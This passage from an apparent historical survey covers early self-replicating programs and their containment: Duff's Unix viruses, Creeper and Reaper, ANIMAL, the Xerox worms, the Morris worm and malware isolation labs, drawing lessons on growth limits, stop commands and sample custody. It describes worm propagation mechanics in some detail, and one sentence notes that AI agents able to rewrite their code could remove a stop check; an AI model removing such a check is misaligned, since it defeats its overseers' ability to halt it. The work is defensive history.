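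McIlroy (2017) disputed part of this story in *TUHS Digest, Vol 24, Issue 72*, a mailing list on Unix history. He wrote that the system's secrecy rules had already been working well. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, McIlroy (2021) said that integrity control, which protects trusted programs from alteration, exposed the virus. On this account, Giacobini accidentally repeated Cohen's Univac result, because rules designed to keep secrets did not stop a virus from spreading.

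Duff had no reliable way to know that Giacobini had not received the cure. An experimenter should list every machine that may hold a copy and cross each one off only after a separate check has found it clean. Experimenters can do this check because they know what their own virus looks like and can search for it, provided it does not change as it spreads. Cohen's proof that no program can recognise every possible virus does not rule out such a search.

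### Backups

Bell Labs kept backups on write-once optical disks, so nobody could erase the virus from them. Almost a year after the experiments ended, the virus broke out again. Duff reported that people blamed the backups because they could find no other explanation, so the backups are a likely but unproven cause.

Cohen had foreseen the problem in 1987. One way to remove a virus that nobody can detect reliably is to delete every file written since it first appeared, but if it has been present for a long time, that means discarding the backups too. Duff was better placed because his program could detect the virus. He could have had it check every file restored from a backup made after May 1987, for as long as those disks remained in use. Leaving the test machines out of the backup schedule would have been simpler, but it would have covered only the machines Duff expected to infect, and the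 distribution system had put the virus on many others.

Backups also helped Duff. His second virus damaged a couple of scripts, and he easily recovered them from backup copies.

### The second virus

Duff wrote the second virus as an example for the 1989 paper. It infected shell scripts, which are text files of commands, so it could run on most Unix computers and not just VAXes. While Duff was debugging it, it got loose on his machine and infected about 140 files within an hour. Several copies were soon searching for more, and the machine's workload rose from its usual 1.25 or less to about 17. Duff had to stop the machine in the middle of a working day and spend three hours cleaning the disks, which annoyed about ten colleagues. He felt "extremely fortunate" that the virus had not reached the laboratory's network. He still printed its full text in the paper, with a warning not to run it.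 Cohen refused as a matter of policy to publish the source code of any virus.

Duff argued that researchers "cannot reasonably conduct experiments except on live systems". This is partly true when the aim is to measure how a virus spreads among people, although Cohen's monitoring shows that experiments on live systems do not always require releasing a virus. The argument does not apply to debugging, which requires no other users. Both of Duff's viruses first got loose during testing on a shared machine. His paper also describes a better place to test suspicious software, a computer that can be disconnected from all communications and whose disks can be wiped and reloaded.

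## Growth limits and stop commands: ANIMAL and the Xerox worms

Duff could halt his virus only by finding and repairing the infected files. Years earlier, other programmers had written limits into their replicators or built a separate program or signal to stop every copy.

### Creeper and Reaper

In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote Creeper to show that a program could move between computers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. He was building RSEXEC, a system for sending programs to a less busy computer, or to one that held the data they needed. Creeper started to print a file, stopped, found another computer with the same operating system (TENEX), transferred itself there and started running again. Kopriva explained in *50 years of malware?* (2021) that Creeper removed itself from each machine as it left, so only one copy existed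 at a time.

Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson later made a version that sometimes copied itself instead of moving. In OSNews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014), Tomlinson said it could have visited at most 28 machines, all run by collaborators who had agreed to install RSEXEC. The team ran it only a few times. RSEXEC unpacked and started each arriving program, so Creeper could not spread to a machine without it, even if Creeper's own code had a bug.

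Tomlinson also wrote Reaper, which travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper and terminated them. He explained that a faulty program might fail to notice where it had already been and keep replicating forever, though he also said that he wrote Reaper purely for the satisfaction of doing it. It was hard to know when Reaper had finished. With 28 machines, it could keep a list and visit them all, unless the network became disconnected. Tomlinson did not mention that a copy of Creeper could also jump from a machine Reaper had not yet reached to one it had already checked, so a single round is enough only if the copies have stopped moving.

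Tomlinson recalled no unintended problems on any machine. He was speaking more than forty years later and had kept no code, so it is hard to check how well Reaper worked.

### ANIMAL and PERVADE

ANIMAL was a game that asked questions to guess which animal the player had in mind. Its author, John Walker, worked for a large engineering company that used a Univac mainframe. Users of other Univac machines kept asking for copies, and Walker disliked mailing them tapes. In January 1975, as he recalled in *The Animal Episode*, he wrote a routine called PERVADE to distribute the game.

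While the player answered questions, PERVADE looked through every directory the player was allowed to use. If a directory had no copy of ANIMAL, or only an older one, PERVADE put the current version there. It checked the status of files extensively to avoid damaging anyone's data, and it did not overwrite unrelated programs with the same name. A new version replaced the old one, so copies did not pile up and fill the disk. The Morris worm of 1988 also checked for existing copies, but its check was faulty.

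These precautions limited ANIMAL to one copy per directory but did not limit how many directories or machines it could reach. Some directories were shared, so other people soon found the game and ran it, which gave PERVADE access to their directories too. Eventually someone with special privileges played, and PERVADE copied the game into the system library, where everyone could use it. Within days it was in every directory of a system with hundreds of users.

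People carried ANIMAL further on tapes they exchanged for other reasons. About a week after Walker started it in San Francisco, it was well established on a company machine near Washington, D.C., and within a month or so it was at numerous Univac sites. Several people told Walker that Univac's own software distribution tapes contained it, though he never confirmed this. He used no bug and broke no access rule, but he doesn't mention getting permission from the owners of these machines, so starting ANIMAL counts as a release.

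Walker's file checks also didn't prevent a side effect. If someone typed only the name of a directory, the Univac system ran whichever program had arrived there most recently. Engineers near Washington relied on this feature to start their own programs. PERVADE left their files intact, but after it copied ANIMAL into their directories, a user who tried to run a thermal design program would often get ANIMAL instead and be told to think of an animal. Site managers found the episode funny, which disappointed Walker, who had wanted them to consider what a malicious version could do.

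### What ended ANIMAL's spread

In 1976 Univac released a new operating system that changed the format of the tables PERVADE read. PERVADE could no longer parse them, so it treated every directory as ineligible for a copy and exited. On every machine that switched to the new system, ANIMAL still ran as a game but no longer copied itself.

This was partly luck. Univac had designed the change before Walker wrote PERVADE, and he could easily have adapted the routine if he had still been working with Univac machines. But his caution helped, because PERVADE copied only after its checks had succeeded. A program that copied by default might have kept copying, or damaged files. An experimenter can use the same principle deliberately by making each copy check for a current permission, such as a file that only the machine's owner can create, and do nothing if it cannot find or read one.

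Walker's colleagues had proposed a different fix, a new version of ANIMAL that would replace all the old copies and delete itself on a set date. Walker says nobody did this, despite a popular story that someone did. He had objected that the replacement would probably miss a copy somewhere, especially on archive tapes kept for decades. Once the replacement deleted itself, nothing would stop the surviving copy from spreading again.

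### How the Xerox worms copied themselves

John Shoch and Jon Hupp built their worms at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, where an Ethernet network connected more than 100 Alto personal computers. They first described the work in *Notes on the "Worm" programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1980). Cox noted in *Worms and Distributed Computations* (2008) that an Alto had only enough memory for one program at a time, and that people usually closed theirs before going home. The machine then tested its memory chips, which were unreliable. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985), this test could report a faulty chip over the network before the user noticed a problem. The test program also answered the worm's queries.

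Each worm consisted of several segments, one per machine, and each segment carried a number giving how many there should be in total. If there were too few, Shoch and Hupp had a segment proceed as follows:

1. It asked another machine whether it was idle, starting from its own network address and working upwards.
2. If the memory test was running there, the test replied that the machine was free.
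3. The segment asked the machine to restart over the network, using the segment as the source of its new program.
4. The machine requested the program through the standard restart procedure.
5. The segment sent a copy of itself, which first worked out which machine it was on and then joined the worm.

Every segment regularly sent a status report to all the others. If one sent no report for too long, the rest removed it from their lists and assigned one of the remaining segments to find a replacement. With n segments, each round of reports took n(n − 1) messages, which is 6 for three segments but 9,900 for a hundred. Many of the worms had only three or four segments, and several small worms could work together on a bigger job.

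A segment released a machine by restarting it with the memory test, which made it available again. Users could also take back a machine at any time by restarting it. In one version used for testing, each segment shut down after a random interval, but the other segments replaced it, so this did not limit how long the worm ran. An expiry time limits how long a population lasts only if new copies inherit the original deadline.

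### Precautions at Xerox

Shoch and Hupp worried that a worm might write to a disk that someone had left in an idle machine, so they left the disk driver, the software needed to operate the disk, out of every worm program. This protected the disks better than an instruction not to use them, since a worm could not write to a disk even by mistake. They found no attempted disk writes. This did not protect the shared file servers, which a program could still reach over the network.

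The Altos provided another safeguard. Nothing on the network could force an Alto to restart while it was running a program, so the worm could restart one only if the machine accepted its request. In practice, the memory test accepted the request without asking the owner. Bontchev pointed out that a virus that asks a person for permission can interrupt urgent work, for instance on a hospital computer, and automatic acceptance avoided this problem. But acceptance showed only that a machine was idle, so Shoch and Hupp still depended on the users' trust and cooperation.

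They also built in an emergency stop. A separate control program could send a stop packet, a command for every running worm to halt regardless of what else it was doing.

### The overnight failure

One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines to test its control mechanism. The next morning they found dozens of Altos that had apparently crashed. When someone restarted the memory test on one of them, the worm soon took over the machine, loaded its program and crashed it again.

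Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted in transit between machines and that its start-up code no longer worked. Some segments were still running and trying to add machines, but each new machine crashed before it could join the worm. Nobody knew where in the large building these segments were running, and some of the machines were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp sent the stop packet, which ended all worm activity, but about 100 machines had already crashed.

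The worm already had a growth limit, the number of segments it was supposed to have. According to Shoch and Hupp, the limit failed because it counted only working segments, not crashed machines, so the worm stayed below its target and kept trying to add segments. By then its reproduction number was close to zero because the new copies did not work, but it went on disabling machines.

A limit on attempts would have reduced the damage. If each segment had stopped after ten failed loads, three surviving segments could have crashed at most 30 machines. A checksum might also have helped if the experimenter had calculated it from the original program. A segment normally sent a copy of the program it was running, so a new checksum calculated for each transfer would not have detected corruption already present in the sender.

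### When the network splits

A worm can also outgrow its limit when every copy works correctly. Shoch and Hupp gave the example of a worm with two segments at opposite ends of an Ethernet cable, with a repeater (a device that passes signals along) in the middle. The letters in this table stand for machines:

| Stage | Left half | Right half | Machines in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | A | B | 2 |
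| Someone disconnects the repeater, and A and B stop hearing each other | A | B | 2 |
| Each segment assumes the other is dead and recruits a new partner | A, C | B, D | 4 |
| Someone reconnects the repeater | A, C | B, D | 4 |

There are now two complete worms, because each half followed the rule correctly on the information it had. If a split leaves at least one segment in each part of the network and there are enough idle machines, every part rebuilds the full number of segments, so a three-segment worm split between two parts becomes six segments. Disconnecting the same repeater again would add nothing, because each worm now lies entirely on one side, but a break between A and C could produce a third worm.

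One-way communication faults caused similar trouble. If A's messages reached B but B's did not reach A, B could continue as normal while A searched for a replacement for B. It was also hard to set how long a worm should wait before replacing a silent segment. Some worms replaced a segment after a single lost message, then had to remove the extra one when the original turned out to be still running. Others reacted so slowly that they gradually died out.

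Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having segments exchange more information and check it more carefully. A segment that repeatedly had trouble receiving reports was programmed to treat itself as the cause and shut down. This is a safer response to missing reports in an experiment, where losing a copy usually matters less than gaining an unwanted one.

### The worm watcher

Shoch and Hupp then wrote a separate program, the worm watcher, to monitor the local network. If a worm grew beyond certain limits, the watcher could shrink it or shut it down. It also logged changes in each segment, which they found invaluable for working out what had gone wrong and when. After the initial test period, the worms ran flawlessly until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

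The watcher could compare the whole worm's size with its limit, whereas each segment had only the other segments' reports. Shoch and Hupp do not specify what the watcher would count, but the choice would have mattered. Very few segments may have been working on the night of the failure, so a watcher that counted only working segments might have missed the problem. Counting requests to load a program would have revealed it.

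In *Benevolent Worms* (2008), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that spreading software like a virus is inherently bad, whatever the software does. He wrote that good distribution lets people choose what they want, stop or remove it easily, and know what is installed where. ANIMAL did badly on all of these. The Xerox worms did much better, and Bontchev listed them among his good examples of self-replicating programs. Schneier's objection is strongest where owners have not consented, so it applies less to the Xerox worms. Bontchev also reported the argument that a non-replicating program could do any useful job a virus does. A central machine could have loaded the Altos one by one, probably more slowly, but with no copies to track down when something went wrong.

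### What a stop command needs

A stop command works only if every running copy is still listening for it. On the night of the failure, the suspected corruption affected the worm's start-up code but left the code that recognised the stop packet intact in the surviving segments. If that code had been corrupted, Shoch and Hupp could have had to search the building for machines still running the worm. The check for a stop command should therefore run outside the replicator where possible, for instance in a hypervisor that can switch off the whole virtual machine. This matters more for AI agents that can rewrite their own code, since they could remove the check. A stop command has no effect on stored copies, so it would not have stopped a copy of ANIMAL on an archive tape from running later.

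The network also has to carry the stop command to every copy. If Shoch and Hupp had sent the stop packet while the repeater was disconnected, it would have reached only half the cable. Copies on the other half could have kept running and later recruited machines on the side that had stopped. An experimenter should therefore keep sending the command until every part of the network has reconnected and someone has checked each machine. Unplugging machines in an emergency can stop further spread, but any copies on them then can't receive the command.

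The program that sends the stop command must be independent of the worm. At Xerox, a separate control program sent the stop packet, so it did not rely on a healthy segment of the worm to relay it. The machine running the control program should also refuse the worm's requests to load a program, or the worm could crash the control program before anyone used it.

An experimenter can make a lost signal safe by replacing the stop command with a signed permission to run, which expires quickly and must be renewed. If the network splits, the copies that the experimenter can no longer reach halt when their permissions expire. This works only if the copies follow the rule, so the experimenter still needs a check outside the replicator.

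Stopping many copies at once can overload the servers their machines need to restart. In tests of the Ethernet, Shoch and Hupp used worms to load a test program on as many as 120 machines. When a test ended, all the machines needed to fetch the memory test from the same few servers, which could not always handle the load. Shoch and Hupp therefore had each machine wait a roughly random time before restarting. In an emergency, the copies should halt immediately and only the restarts should be delayed.

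## The Morris worm: a release with a faulty growth limit

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the internet, which then connected about 60,000 computers. The worm had a rule to stop copies piling up on a machine, but the rule was faulty. By the next morning thousands of computers were running the worm, many with so many copies that they could do little else. Unlike the Xerox researchers, Morris had not asked the machines' owners for permission and had no way to halt the copies.

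The worm broke into computers by exploiting flaws in two common network programs, guessing passwords, and using the trusted logins often set up between machines on a local network. It could run only on Sun-3 workstations and VAX computers with versions of Unix derived from Berkeley's.

### The first days

Eichin and Rochlis, members of an MIT team that took the worm apart, report in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989) that mail logs at Cornell show tests of one break-in method from 19 October. The logs also show the worm starting at about 5:02 p.m. on 2 November and reaching a second Cornell machine two minutes later. Spafford, in *The Internet Worm Incident*, could not tell whether this was a last test or the launch, because a machine at MIT was infected at about 6 p.m. and may have been the real starting point. The Second Circuit, the federal court that heard Morris's appeal, stated in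 *United States v. Morris* (1991) that he released the worm from MIT to disguise its origin.

The worm had reached Stanford by 9 p.m. Just before midnight it reached a gateway machine at the University of Utah, where the load average (roughly, the number of programs competing for the processor) climbed to 100 within the hour. Princeton's main computer crashed at a load of 68. At Purdue University, the machines were so overloaded on Thursday morning that Spafford could not read his mail, which included a warning about the worm. He took the overload for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart.

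Most sites had removed the worm by Friday evening, according to the US General Accounting Office's report to Congress, *Computer Security* (1989). Spafford recorded that network monitors still detected infection attempts in early December, apparently from missed copies.

### One copy in seven

Copies on the same machine were supposed to find each other and thin themselves out:

1. A new copy, once running, tried to contact an older copy on the same machine.
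2. If one answered, the two exchanged fixed numbers to confirm that each was a copy of the worm.
3. Each then sent the other a random number. If the sum was even, the new copy was to quit. If it was odd, the older one was.

But each new copy had a one in seven chance of skipping the check for other copies, and a copy that skipped it never looked for others later. According to the Second Circuit, Morris worried that administrators would defeat the worm by programming their machines to falsely report that they already had a copy.

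In the court's slightly different account of the rule, the worm checked a machine for an existing copy before copying itself there, and copied itself anyway every seventh time it found one. According to both analyses of the code, the new copy was already running when it made the choice, and the choice was random. Every arrival therefore used some of the machine's processing time, even if the new copy later quit.

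Suppose 70 copies reach one machine and the rest of the check works perfectly. About 60 of them take the check, and all but one of those eventually quit. The other ten or so run until someone kills them or restarts the machine. The exact number varies, but the chance that all 70 take the check is (6/7)^70, or about 1 in 50,000. If 700 copies arrive, about 100 keep running. The rule made copies accumulate seven times more slowly, but it set no maximum.

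Morris also counted on restarts. The court noted that people typically shut a computer down every week or two, which would have killed every copy on it. Restarts could hold the average at one permanent copy only if no more than seven copies reached a machine between them, or about one a day at most. One machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell alone in seven and a half hours. If all had succeeded, they would have left about 32 permanent copies.

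Eichin and Rochlis pointed out that a machine with several copies also spread the worm faster, perhaps in proportion to their number, because each copy shuffled its list of targets differently. If a machine has 70 infected neighbours, each running one copy that reaches it once, it ends up with about 11 copies, counting the ordinary one. If the same happens to its neighbours, the next round brings 770 arrivals, of which 110 stay. Real machines would have slowed down long before that, but the calculation shows why a modest-looking exception could overwhelm a computer overnight. A copy that ran for more than 12 hours also cleared its record of machines it had already infected, so it could attack them all again.

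### Other faults in the check

Removing the one-in-seven exception would not have been enough. Eichin and Rochlis found further faults by reading the code and by running the checking routines on a test machine:

- **Late quitting.** A copy that lost the draw did not stop at once. It first gathered lists of machines and users, tried the obvious passwords and then tried ten words from its dictionary. It could infect other machines in the meantime.
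- **Simultaneous arrivals.** If several copies started on a clean machine within roughly 5 to 20 seconds of each other, none found an older copy. All of them then tried to become the one that answered later arrivals. One succeeded, and the rest carried on where no future check could find them.
- **Interrupted checks.** If an older copy lost the draw to one newcomer, it stopped answering. Any others that were waiting to be checked lost their connection and kept running.
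- **Slow machines.** The two copies had to reply within time limits. On a busy machine they often missed them, and the new copy assumed that it was alone.

The last fault is the most instructive for designing a growth limit. Extra copies slowed the machine, which made the check fail more often and so allowed more copies. A growth limit has to work on an overloaded machine, because that is where it is needed. The worm's check also let a copy continue after any error, whereas Walker's PERVADE routine copied ANIMAL only after its checks had succeeded.

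Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading. Eichin and Rochlis gave more weight to the timing faults. Neither analysis measured how many surplus copies each fault produced, so the main cause remains uncertain.

### Measured against the six barriers

| Barrier | What the Morris worm had |
|---|---|
| Code that cannot run elsewhere | Nothing. It ran on the two most popular types of machine on the internet. |
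| Isolated machines and networks | No known isolated trial. Morris tested early versions on Cornell's networked computers. |
| Limits written into the code | The faulty duplicate check. It had no expiry date and no limit on the number of machines. |
| Monitoring and stop commands | No stop command. A routine that should occasionally have sent one byte to a computer at Berkeley never worked. |
| Clean-up | A restart killed the copies on a machine, but others could reinfect it until someone repaired the flaws. |
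| Custody of samples | Nothing. Anyone with an infected machine could capture a copy. |

Clean-up was easier than it had been for Duff, because the worm ran in memory, deleted its own files and did not alter other programs. Morris designed it this way to make it hard to find, but the design also kept working copies out of most backups. Reinfection was the harder problem. Staff at MIT's Statistics Center spent part of Thursday removing the worm from their workstations, but the machines kept reinfecting each other.

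An isolated trial was feasible. By 1 a.m. on Friday the MIT team had set up two workstations and a monitoring computer behind a network bridge, and by 3:40 a.m. they had the worm running there. They decided not to cut the test machines off completely, because the machines relied on file servers and name servers elsewhere. They thought they could have built a standalone system, given more time, if the risk had justified it. The bridge provided only weak containment, but the worm had already spread across the internet by then.

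Morris had at least two weeks to test the worm. A trial on two or three machines might have missed the problem, because few copies would have reached each machine. A better test would have been to start 70 copies one after another on a single disconnected machine, which would have left about ten running. An experimenter should test a growth limit at the load expected in the real run, and then well above it.

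The worm also had no equivalent of the Xerox stop packet. Some administrators tried to improvise one by setting the worm's internal quit signal in advance on their own machines. This had almost no effect, because a copy obeyed the signal only after its first rounds of password guessing. Morris wanted a worm that others could not easily kill, and an ordinary stop command would have defeated that aim. A digitally signed command, which Bontchev proposed for useful replicators, would have let only Morris halt the worm.

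### The warning that came too late

When Morris saw how fast the worm was spreading, he contacted a friend at Harvard, Andy Sudduth. At 3:34 a.m. on Thursday, Sudduth posted an anonymous message to a mailing list for network specialists. He wrote that a virus might be loose on the internet, gave three steps for stopping it, and said he hoped it was a hoax.

The message was useful because one of its steps dealt with a flaw in a program for looking up users, which apparently none of the investigators had yet identified. Berkeley sent out a repair for the mail program shortly before 6 a.m., but the worm reinfected machines at Purdue that day even though they had installed the repair. An engineer at Berkeley worked out the flaw in the lookup program at about 8 a.m. and emailed his colleagues, who did not read his email for more than 12 hours. Berkeley published a repair for it that evening, at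 least 15 hours after Sudduth had described one.

Sudduth's message took about 50 hours to reach MIT's Project Athena. Eichin and Rochlis put the delay at 26 hours, but the time stamps they reproduce run from early Thursday to early Saturday. The message was stuck at a relay computer that was off the network for most of the crisis. Many sites had shut down their mail to keep the worm out, but the worm had other ways in, so they mainly cut themselves and their neighbours off from advice.

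The anonymous warning might not have helped much even if it had arrived promptly, since the worm had already been spreading for ten hours and administrators had little reason to trust an anonymous note. Telephoning the people who ran the affected networks would have been better, but even experienced staff did not know whom to call. An experimenter should collect those names and numbers before the experiment starts, and should not rely on the network under test to deliver a warning.

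### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

Accounts of the worm often say it infected 6,000 computers. The number goes back to Thursday evening, when a Boston television crew interviewed two MIT officials, James Bruce and Jeff Schiller. They said the internet had 60,000 computers and estimated that the worm had infected 10 percent of the 2,000 at MIT. Reporters applied MIT's percentage to the whole internet. Some explained the calculation, but others reported only that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

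The 60,000 figure came from a presentation to internet engineers the month before and was reasonably sound. Eichin and Rochlis called the 10 percent "a pure guess". Even an accurate count at MIT would have been a poor guide to other sites, because they had different proportions of vulnerable machines.

GAO found no official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one. It cited a Harvard researcher who had questioned users over the internet and estimated the total at 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford's estimate of less than 5 percent, which he did not explain, also implies fewer than about 3,000. A Stanford user's report suggests the total may have been higher. It said on the Friday that the worm had reached most of the campus's Unix machines and mentioned a figure of about 2,500. If that was accurate, Stanford alone had more than 1,250 infections. This evidence supports little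 more than a rough range of one thousand to several thousand.

The cost estimates are even less reliable. The same Harvard researcher put total losses between $100,000 and $10 million. NASA's Ames Research Center reported losses of $72,500 and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory $100,000, mostly in staff time. If those figures are right, the two sites alone lost more than the researcher's minimum. The appeal court gave a range of $200 to more than $53,000 per site. Both laboratories' figures are well above $53,000, so the court probably used different data. The worm destroyed no files, so the losses were computing time and the hours people spent removing it.

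### An experiment that went wrong, or an intrusion?

Some features of the code suggest an experiment, or at least an unfinished program. It contained nothing intended to damage data, and it was designed to limit its load on each machine. Its author had left readable names on the internal routines, which Eichin and Rochlis took as a hint that the release was premature. Other features suggest a deliberate intrusion. The worm disguised itself as an ordinary system program, and the one-in-seven rule was meant to frustrate anyone trying to stop it.

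Spafford (1989), in *The Internet Worm*, thought someone had probably started the worm on purpose and meant it to spread widely, because it needed a complicated set of instructions to start and had no mechanism to stop. But he objected to people who claimed to know Morris's motive from the code. Morris had made no public statement at that point, and Spafford noted that people were guessing when they called the worm a harmless experiment, a demonstration or a prank.

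Morris may also have known that worms could get out of control. *Happy birthday Morris worm* (McJones, 2019) quotes a message in which the programmer Paul Winalski recalled accidentally bringing down the internal engineering network of the computer company DEC with a worm in 1980. Winalski said that a project leader told Morris about this when Morris was a summer intern at DEC. This is a second-hand memory from decades later, and Winalski did not say how much detail Morris heard.

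The 1986 law made it a crime to intentionally access certain computers without authorisation and thereby cause losses of at least $1,000. Morris argued on appeal that the government had to prove he intended the losses too. The court accepted that he had wanted to demonstrate weak security and had not expected so much copying, but it ruled that the government had to prove only intentional access. It reached this conclusion because the law's 1984 predecessor had stated the mental requirement twice, once for access and once for damage, and Congress had kept only the first.

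Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was allowed to send mail to other machines. The court replied that he had used holes in the mail and lookup programs to enter other computers, which was nothing like the programs' intended purpose. The worm also guessed passwords on machines where he had no account.

The two groups Reynolds described were therefore arguing about different things. Morris deliberately started the worm on other people's machines, which makes it a release, and the overload that followed was an accident. Only the run at Cornell an hour earlier could count as an escape, if it was a test and its copies got out. Under the ruling, an experimenter who deliberately sent a worm into other people's computers could not use an honest belief that it was harmless as a defence.

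A jury convicted Morris, and in May 1990 the trial court sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision. The appeal court upheld the conviction. Cornell had already suspended him for at least a year. Its commission of inquiry called his conduct unethical but recommended a punishment that would not jeopardise his career in computing.

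### The response and the founding of CERT

University staff and students did most of the work to stop the worm. Teams at MIT and Berkeley had reconstructed its program by Friday morning. They worked mainly through people they already knew, and because both teams had stayed connected to the internet, they could exchange code and publish fixes. The MIT team decided not to publish its reconstruction because adding a destructive line or two to it would have been far easier than writing a new worm from a description.

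The episode also changed what funders expected of experimenters. At the end of November, a National Science Foundation panel declared it unethical to disrupt networks "purposefully or through negligence". Reynolds recorded that the panel's list of harms included using unplanned resources for control and eradication, so an experiment could breach the standard even if the clean-up was the only harm it caused.

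On 8 November researchers and officials met at the National Computer Security Center and recommended a permanent centre for handling such emergencies. On 29 November an intruder broke into a computer on Milnet, the military part of the internet, and officials cut Milnet's links to the Arpanet. They described the disconnection as a test, which added to two days of confusion. After this second incident, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, founded the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to security emergencies.

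CERT's charter initially covered only the Arpanet and Milnet. Its staff hoped that other networks would form similar teams, but Spafford worried that several teams might struggle to coordinate or become rivals. In June 1989 GAO still saw no focal point for security across the whole internet and recommended that the President's science adviser coordinate the creation of one.

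## How malware laboratories isolate and store live samples

The MIT team had one night to set up a place to run the Morris worm. Antivirus researchers routinely ran unfamiliar viruses, so they set up permanent laboratories. A virus of the 1990s usually carried everything it needed to copy itself, so researchers could study it on machines with no outside connection. Later malicious software (malware) often did little until it received instructions over the internet, so researchers had to decide which connections to allow.

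### From receiving a sample to wiping the machine

Kleiner, in *The Internet Strikes Back* (1997), described a visit to IBM's virus isolation laboratory in Hawthorne, New York. It was a small, windowless room lined with PCs, and it held most of the roughly 12,000 viruses then known. Jeffrey Kephart of IBM demonstrated a system for analysing new ones automatically:

1. Kephart infected a PC from a floppy disk. The antivirus program did not recognise the virus, but it noticed that a file had changed since its last check.
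2. The suspect file went in encrypted form to a second machine, the analyser.
3. The analyser decrypted the file and scanned it again, in case somebody had already reported the virus.
4. It ran the file inside a virtual computer that also contained decoy programs. It opened, copied and ran the decoys to give the virus every chance to infect them.
5. It compared the decoys with their original versions to work out how the virus attached itself. It then chose a signature, a short piece of the virus's code that did not appear in any of tens of thousands of legitimate programs.
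6. It sent the signature and repair instructions back to the infected PC.

The demonstration took about a minute. Only a fragment of the virus and a description of its effects left the analyser, so the people who needed the results never had to handle a working copy.

IBM stored its samples less carefully, leaving hundreds of infectious floppy disks on counters and in half-open drawers, where anyone in the room could have taken one. Encrypting the samples would have helped, because nobody can run an encrypted virus by accident and a thief would also need the key.

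Klaus Brunnstein founded the Virus Test Center at the University of Hamburg in 1988, according to Virus Help Team's *Amiga Antivirus Test from Virus Test Center in Hamburg*. The center kept samples to compare antivirus products, so it had to test every product on the same viruses. For one round of tests, it froze its collections as they stood on 31 March 1999. A frozen collection is also easier to guard, since staff can check it against a fixed list and notice if something is missing.

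### The room at Calgary

The University of Calgary built a laboratory for an autumn 2003 course in which students wrote their own viruses. *Creating a Secure Computer Virus Laboratory* (Aycock and Barker, 2004) describes the laboratory from the first inspection to the final wiping of the disks.

The laboratory was a brick-walled room with one door, behind two sets of card locks. If the door stayed open too long, an alarm alerted campus security. The lock stayed shut during a power cut, but people could always get out. Technicians disabled and physically disconnected every network port in the room. The only cables leaving the room carried pictures from two cameras to a computer outside.

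Aycock and Barker chose a mixture of operating systems and processors for the laboratory so that a virus that got out of a virtual computer would be less likely to spread. The students' PCs ran Linux, but students could start only one program on them, the hypervisor VMware, which runs a virtual computer inside the real one. Inside that virtual computer, they worked in a different operating system, FreeBSD. The laboratory's server had another type of processor and a third operating system.

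People could not carry disks or electronic devices, even switched off, past a line of bright tape on the floor. Only technical staff and the instructor could move them across, under separate rules. Aycock and Barker had first planned to let students bring disks in as long as the disks never left, but they dropped the idea after reviewers objected. The reviewers of their plans included Fred Cohen and Sarah Gordon.

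Students could not take results out electronically. They could print their code to help with debugging, but the printouts had to stay in the room. Students put unwanted printouts through a slot into a locked filing cabinet, and staff shredded them.

Aycock checked the room himself before it opened, because he had not set up the machines and so was more likely to notice what the technicians had missed. He went through the settings of every computer and picked two at random to take apart. He found a few minor problems, which the technicians corrected. The university also told its cleaners to stay out.

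When the last assignment was due, staff cancelled the students' access, removed all the paper and wiped the disks to a Royal Canadian Mounted Police standard. The wiping program did not run on the server, so they connected its disks to one of the PCs and wiped them there. They also cleared the printer's memory, which is easy to forget.

The plan was weakest on what to do after an escape. Aycock and Barker had arranged only for a forensic investigation, and they admitted that they might not reach the right people at antivirus companies in time. Andy Sudduth had a similar problem in 1988, when his warning about the Morris worm arrived too late to help. Aycock and Barker also had not measured how well the non-technical safeguards worked.

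### Radio signals

Wireless devices can communicate even when network cables are disconnected, so Calgary banned phones, laptops and other wireless equipment from the laboratory. Aycock removed his own phone at the door, where students could see him. He and Barker also considered jamming wireless signals, but first wanted to examine how much protection that would give.

Test phones used to study a worm that spreads over Bluetooth have to run inside a shielded room or box, whose metal lining weakens radio signals so much that phones outside cannot receive them. Banning or jamming radio signals would stop the worm from escaping, but would also stop it from spreading between the test phones. A poor seal around the door, or a cable through the wall, can let signals out, so the experimenter should test the shielding with harmless transmissions on every frequency the phones use before bringing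 in a worm.

### Who could have a sample

Antivirus researchers regularly received requests for viruses. In *The EICAR standard anti-virus test file*, Ducklin (1997), who worked for the antivirus company Sophos, advised sending strongly encrypted samples to fellow researchers whom the sender knew well and trusted. Few countries had laws against exchanging viruses privately, but Ducklin thought it clearly irresponsible to supply them to anyone who asked.

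Researchers therefore relied heavily on personal reputation, which they could build through small professional groups such as CARO, the Computer Antivirus Research Organization. Some groups also had written codes of conduct. Calgary taught students two of these, from the antivirus associations AVIEN and EICAR, before letting them into the laboratory.

Under this system, a recipient could pass a sample on without the sender's knowledge, the same weakness Cohen had found in shared computers. Encryption protects a sample in transit but does not control what the recipient does after decrypting it. A sender can reduce this risk by keeping a list of recipients and making each agree not to pass the sample on.

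The system also made it hard for newcomers to get samples, since they had to be known before anyone would trust them. Harley, Myers and Willems (2010) explained in *Test Files and Product Evaluation* that researchers traditionally referred people without trusted contacts to substitutes, especially the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus products detect as if it were a virus. It is useful for checking that a product is switched on, but it cannot show how a virus spreads because it does not copy itself.

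By 2011 collections had grown too large for anyone to examine by hand. Rossow, Dietrich and colleagues, in *Prudent Practices for Designing Malware Experiments* (2012), used 44,958 different files that people and companies had submitted to a public analysis service in one month. They estimated that between 3 and 33 percent were legitimate software. The custodian of such a collection can still control who receives it but can no longer say what each file does.

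### The dispute over writing viruses

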